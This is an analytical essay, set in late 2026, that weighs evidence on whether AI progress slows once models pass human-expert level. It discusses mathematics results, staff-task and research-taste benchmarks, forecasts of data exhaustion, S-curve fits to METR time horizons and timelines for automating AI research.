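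In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations. Many experts had believed the exponent was 2. Aaronson had doubted that, but never expected a proof that it was higher to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

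Progress has not visibly paused at the level of top experts. Models went from the level of the best school students to original research in about ten months, and from one celebrated disproof to hundreds of results in another five months.

The number of results is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, though, because AI is working through a stock of problems that people built up over decades. Suppose there are 4,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem below its level. The model starts three standard deviations below the average problem and gains one standard deviation every six months. In the second row, its rate of improvement halves after the first six months.

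| Total problems solved | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 5 | 91 | 635 | 2,000 |
| Progress halves after 6 months | 5 | 91 | 267 | 635 |

Counting solved problems makes steady progress look like it is speeding up. Even in the second row, AI solves 86 new problems in the first half-year, 176 in the second and 368 in the third. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that progress doesn't stop at human level, but they can't rule out a moderate slowdown.

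Success rates would be better evidence. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, so if each family of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. For the ten results in August, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. The rate would then have risen more than fourfold in two months, but the August rate depends on that rumour, and the two lists of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty.

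OpenAI's October result on the Fourier transform barely improved on a method from 1965, and its November result settled the exponent. That is hard to reconcile with progress slowing sharply above expert level, though it is only one problem. The problem also can't provide further evidence, because no better exponent exists for even a much stronger AI to find.

### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, and people graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, both averaging 65%.

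The November round included their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

Most of the faults were errors of judgment. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for any plan to have models grade their own training data.

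Epoch's staff still do these tasks better than the models, so the test isn't evidence for the human-quality ceiling. If progress is slow here, the more likely reasons are that nobody has recorded how people do such work, or that RL on code and mathematics doesn't carry over to it.

It isn't clear that progress is slow, either. If the tasks and the marking stayed the same between rounds, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Counting only fully completed tasks could hide that gain. On a task with ten requirements, raising the success rate on each from 65% to 82% raises the chance of meeting all ten from about 1% to 14%. At that rate, a model could still easily complete none of 11 tasks.

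### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill from October, suggests the opposite. It has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, so better programming couldn't explain a better score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

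The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computation has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. But Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

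A small rise in a model's final score can accompany a doubling of its multiplier because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert takes 40 hours of computation to reach 55 points. One model scores 50 points after 10 hours, 55 after 20 and 60 after 40. It matches the expert with half the computation, so its multiplier is 2. Its successor scores 5 points more at every stage. The successor's final score is only 8% higher, but it reaches 55 points after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4.

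The multiplier is the better guide to how far AI can stretch a lab's computing budget, but it is weaker evidence that models' underlying skill has accelerated. Neither measure shows progress slowing as models caught up with the experts, but there is very little data from beyond that point. If the multiplier doubles every three months, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 is less than four months of progress past the experts.

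TasteVal and Epoch's staff tests conflict less than their headline results suggest. Each TasteVal problem has a fixed goal and a score. The model has to use judgment as it works, but the experiments show whether it was right, which is feedback that Epoch's tasks don't provide.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher in the field had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

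Models are also poor at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and kept 92 pairs with a clear preference. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among human researchers was 77%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often identified the same broad directions, but were far behind the researchers on concrete approaches.

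These two tests can't detect judgment that is better than human. A model that spots a flaw all the researchers missed loses marks in *TASTE*, and one that proposes a better idea than anyone had in 2026 loses marks in *IdeaTaste*. Today's low scores probably reflect weak judgment, since the models also make mistakes that people can easily point out. But if a future model surpasses the experts, its scores on such tests will stop rising, which could look like a slowdown at human level.

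### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

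There is clearly a wide gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and on open-ended tasks. In the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, no model could do any of Epoch's staff tasks to the standard of an employee. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing without a long series of results on open-ended tasks, and Epoch's two rounds are too close together to settle it.

A checker also makes the gap look wider than the difference in underlying skill. OpenAI's model apparently failed on about nine problems out of ten, but those failures wasted little more than computation because a proof checker can pick out the successes. A 10% success rate can therefore transform mathematics but be useless in business, where a client would have to read ten market analyses to find the good one.

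Pachocki expects RL to work in fields where results are harder to check too, and said OpenAI had seen "very encouraging signs" of this. He compares work in these fields to very long projects. A mathematician with a year to solve a problem will know at the end whether they solved it, but deciding what to do on the first day is open-ended. A model that learns to judge partial progress on long proofs might therefore also get better at law or medicine.

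The November results give this some support. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper runs to 111 pages. Finding such a proof must require many choices that no checker can score before the proof is finished. But the lab can still use the final check to decide which choices to reinforce. Pachocki gave no figures for fields without such a check, and OpenAI has an interest in being optimistic.

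Researchers at other companies are divided about how much this matters. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues that RL already generalises to some extent, which makes it unlikely that AI will excel at anything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment yet still fall short in the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, is more struck by the remaining weaknesses. He says a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive, because its poor judgment and inability to check itself hold the work back.

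### One kink or many

If progress slows when AI reaches the level of the best human work, a series of small slowdowns fits the evidence better than one large one. AI passed the best human work on some mathematical problems during 2026 and, if the TasteVal trend is right, passed experts at choosing experiments a few months ago. It hasn't yet reached the standard of Epoch's staff. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes the latest Claude as often expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

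The order also differs between labs. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

A general index would make these slowdowns harder to see by averaging across fields. Suppose the ECI measured ten equally important fields, each contributing 1.4 of its 14 points a year, and progress in each field halved once AI passed the best people. Each time that happened, the index's growth would slow by only 0.7 points a year. If AI passed the best people in all ten fields over five years, growth would fall gradually from 14 points a year to 7, with no sharp drop at any one date. Analysts would do better to look for a slowdown within each field, and so far nobody has found one in mathematics, where AI has gone furthest past human work.

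Mathematics may not be typical, however. It gets close attention because AI succeeded there, partly because labs chose it as a target and could score every attempt. If progress in another field stalled just short of the best experts, it would produce no famous results, and few outsiders would notice. Within mathematics, too, the Riemann hypothesis is widely known, but few people could name any of the thousands of problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve.

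Selection can also make progress look slower than it is, because researchers who want to show the limits of AI tend to choose tasks that current models fail. Epoch's staff tasks are less open to this criticism, because Epoch took them from its ordinary work.

OpenAI could already run a much fairer test by giving each new model the problems that the October model failed to solve, with the same amount of computation, and publishing the share it solves. The list would have to exclude any problem that someone has since solved, because a new model might have learned the answer from its training data.

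## How past forecasts of a slowdown have fared

People have forecast for years that a lack of human data would slow AI, and some of their dates have now passed. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that AI developers would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026, and that this "might slow down ML progress". In a table posted to the Alignment Forum, Epoch AI gave a central estimate of mid-2024 for when this text would run out, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025.

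Developers did not run out of high-quality text as early as researchers forecast in 2022. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises a revised forecast from June 2024, explains why. The researchers had originally estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times without much loss, which increases the effective stock by another factor of two to five. By 2024, Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the total stock estimated in 2022.

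Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the full paper of the same name, which they revised in 2024, put the usable stock at about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the time left was:

t = ln(400/15) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.75 years

That points to the stock of text running out in early 2028. The full model, which also allows for slower growth in computing power, gives a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run would use up the stock sooner, perhaps by 2027.

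The researchers did not forecast that progress would slow at that point. They expected synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to let labs overcome the shortage. They also thought AI would eventually have to learn from its own interactions with the world to know more about it than people do.

Besiroglu, a member of the team, was more pessimistic in public. Most of the debate at the time was about synthetic text. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’*, quoted a computer scientist who compared training on such text to photocopying a photocopy. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman thought it would be strange if the best way to train a model was to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. The article does not mention reinforcement learning, which mattered most over the following year.

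Text seems scarcer now. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* described AI companies buying old books in bulk in July 2026, in orders of 1,000 to a million, while booksellers' volumes rose fivefold within months. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing has a plan through 2028 to build national datasets. But OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, so scarcity has not stopped pretraining from improving. Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data, which OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes. Companies would hardly be buying old books in bulk if Musk's claim were literally true.

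Outsiders may not notice when the stock runs out. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their analysis because the companies had not published the sizes of the models' training sets. The effect would also be gradual. A lab can keep making its models larger while training them on the same text, and Epoch AI estimates that the gains would level off after up to another hundredfold increase in computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, that increase would take a little over three years, so a shortage that began in 2028 would have its full effect only around 2031.

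### An S-curve that flattened too soon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

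A curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizon in June 2025 was about two hours, so the fit implied that horizons would never rise much above four hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the base model's ability, r is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. Suppose the base model stops improving at a horizon of 20 minutes, while reasoning multiplies this by 1, then 2, then 4. The horizon goes from 20 minutes to 40 to 80, which looks exponential until reasoning levels off too. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July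 2026 and then falls below it.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper and had a horizon of about 12 hours. Other ways of fitting METR's data might reduce that by 35%, which would still leave nearly eight hours. The two-part model's forecast was also too low, because a doubling every seven months would have given only about four hours by February. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

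In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranked the S-curve paper first in a "hall of fame" of wrong predictions that a trend would flatten. He ranked solar power forecasts second, which year after year showed growth levelling off when it in fact continued.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that continued exponential growth was plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own. But they compared the curves by squared error in the time horizon rather than in its logarithm. On that measure, a 10% error for a model with a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, while the same percentage error for GPT-2, with its two-second horizon, is 0.2 seconds. A few models from 2025 therefore largely determined which curve appeared to fit best.

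The forecast about base models was wrong. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat from 2023 to 2025, but then it fell quickly. Ge and colleagues had treated a real stall as a limit, though they did say that a breakthrough could change the forecast.

The two-part model is harder to score on the second half of 2026, when it differs most from METR's trend, because AI models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Nguyen and Fithian note that the original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May. In its November update, METR still found exponential growth on tasks that a program can check. That counts against a plateau, although METR had changed the tasks.

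For trends that nobody understands, Alexander's default is Lindy's law, which holds that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another t years is:

P = t / (T + t)

Alexander counts seven years of progress since 2019 and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within the next two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks RL began a new trend in September 2024 would count little more than two years of progress and get a 47% chance. Alexander also leaves open how long researchers can keep inventing new ways to generate data.

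### Forecasts that RL would not be enough

In 2025, Josh You forecast that gains in reasoning models would slow within a year, by mid-2026. The ECI record hardly moved that summer, so the forecast would have looked right at the time, but the autumn releases raised the record by more than enough to make up for this.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted a later slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. Horizons were then doubling about every three and a half months, and would return to doubling every seven months once RL took up a sizeable share of computation. The ECI shows no sign of this yet, but the forecast has another year to run. One reader thought the slowdown had already begun on a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. That length had grown quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier growth rate. The author found this interesting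 but wanted more data before calling it a trend.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel inferred that AI labs did not expect models to learn on the job soon. The labs were paying a supply chain of companies to teach AI models particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that most of this work would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do.

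Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small judgments, so nobody can build a training programme for every one.

Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He also thought that by 2030 AI would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. It is too early to judge either forecast. Neither implies a slowdown on capability charts, since Patel thought models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predicted. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work fit that description well.

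Patel's argument was weaker in calling it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. METR estimates that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss, although speeding up existing research differs from finding a new way to learn.

A reader of the essay replied that each copy of an AI system might need a thousand times as much practice as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could make up for this by practising at the same time and building new training environments from what they found. The reader conceded that this would not work for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 wars.

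### Forecasts still open

New forecasts of a slowdown keep appearing. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote on 10 November that Stanford's long-running study of AI had found that scaling was hitting limits. The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the ECI.

In July, Transformer set out the case that data will slow the race to superintelligence. Sceptics argue that models can't generate realistic synthetic data for messy real-world work until they understand that work, and can't understand it without real data. They cite self-driving cars as a precedent. Programs mastered board games in hours through self-play, but self-driving cars have taken decades because developers can't safely run millions of experiments on the road.

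Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a far more efficient way of learning must exist. An AI that discovered it while working on software could apply it to law or medicine, with a little real-world data as a check. Both sides think AI needs new discoveries to reach general intelligence, and they disagree mainly about whether the discoveries will take months or years.

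In March, *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) gave a different reason for doubt. Lambert argued that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but that the best researchers get many ideas to work together, and that improving one number doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert expected rapid progress for a year or more, but thought the trend would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This forecast is hard to score because it could be right for the ECI, which has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, but wrong for METR's horizons, which have grown exponentially.

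Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if a 10% improvement in AI led to a further improvement of 1 or 2%, which led to a smaller one, and so on, the total would be only 11 to 12.5%. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though he still expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, suggests that the effect is stronger than he thought, at least at that company.

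Cotra and the AI Futures Project both took METR's assessment as a reason to expect much faster progress. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and Cotra compares the effect on Anthropic's researchers to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. By their reading of METR, AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the boldest forecaster in the group had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of an AI that can replace the best researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028.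 The group's full model put it in February 2027 when limited to runs that matched the speedup.

These forecasts treat data very differently.

| Forecast | Assumption about data | Can a lack of data slow progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Reed, in Transformer | AI needs records of real work, which take a long time to collect and learn to use | Yes, by several years |
| Davidson, in Transformer | A way of learning found with mostly synthetic data carries over to other fields | Only briefly |
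| Lambert | Gains from RL may stay narrow | Indirectly, through poor generalisation |
| Naam | No separate assumption; research gets harder and needs more resources | Not directly |
| Cotra | Research depends on labour and experimental computation | No, though ideas get harder to find |
| Lifland and colleagues | Data improves in proportion to algorithms | No, though slower growth in computation can |

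The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the group's model. The model's median date for the full automation of coding was late 2030 with Lifland's settings, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, partly because the model left out data bottlenecks.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a stronger objection to the new dates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR examined how fast AI is automating AI research, where the experts and the data are close at hand. People who expect a long delay usually expect it after AI research is automated, when AI has to master fields where data is hard to collect. METR's findings don't concern those fields, so they should not change these people's minds.

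### What the missed dates rule out

The more strongly a mechanism implied a slowdown by now, the more a failed forecast counts against it. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that RL would soon run out of room for improvement. They expected an 80% chance of a visible slowdown by late 2026 if that was true, and a 20% chance of one from some other cause if it was false. If no slowdown is visible by then, their confidence in the mechanism should fall from 50% to 20%.

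The same person might have thought that the human-quality ceiling, if real, had only a 30% chance of causing a visible slowdown by now, because AI has passed the best people in only a few fields. Seeing no slowdown would then lower their confidence that the ceiling is real only from 50% to 47%. A long list of failed forecasts about text and RL is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling.

In each case where a forecast failed, researchers had found substitutes for the missing data. Filtering and repetition got more out of human text, and only RL went partly beyond it. The record is therefore better evidence that labs can stretch human data than that they can do without it.

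Like those who predicted a slowdown, forecasters who expected very fast progress have been wrong. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, the scenario their group had published in April 2025. They found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. A preliminary update in July raised that figure to 75%.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) are similarly cautious about tests of what AI can't do. They argue that a failed test is evidence about one model on one date, and that since 2019 newer models have overcome such limits within months. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that this trend could stop.

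Forethought's estimate that data problems would at most double the length of an intelligence explosion could not be tested by 2026, because no such explosion has begun. The AI Futures Project's dates may provide the first test. If AI surpasses the best AI researchers in 2027 but takes years longer to surpass the best lawyers and engineers, the project will have been right about automation, though Reed may also have been right about data.
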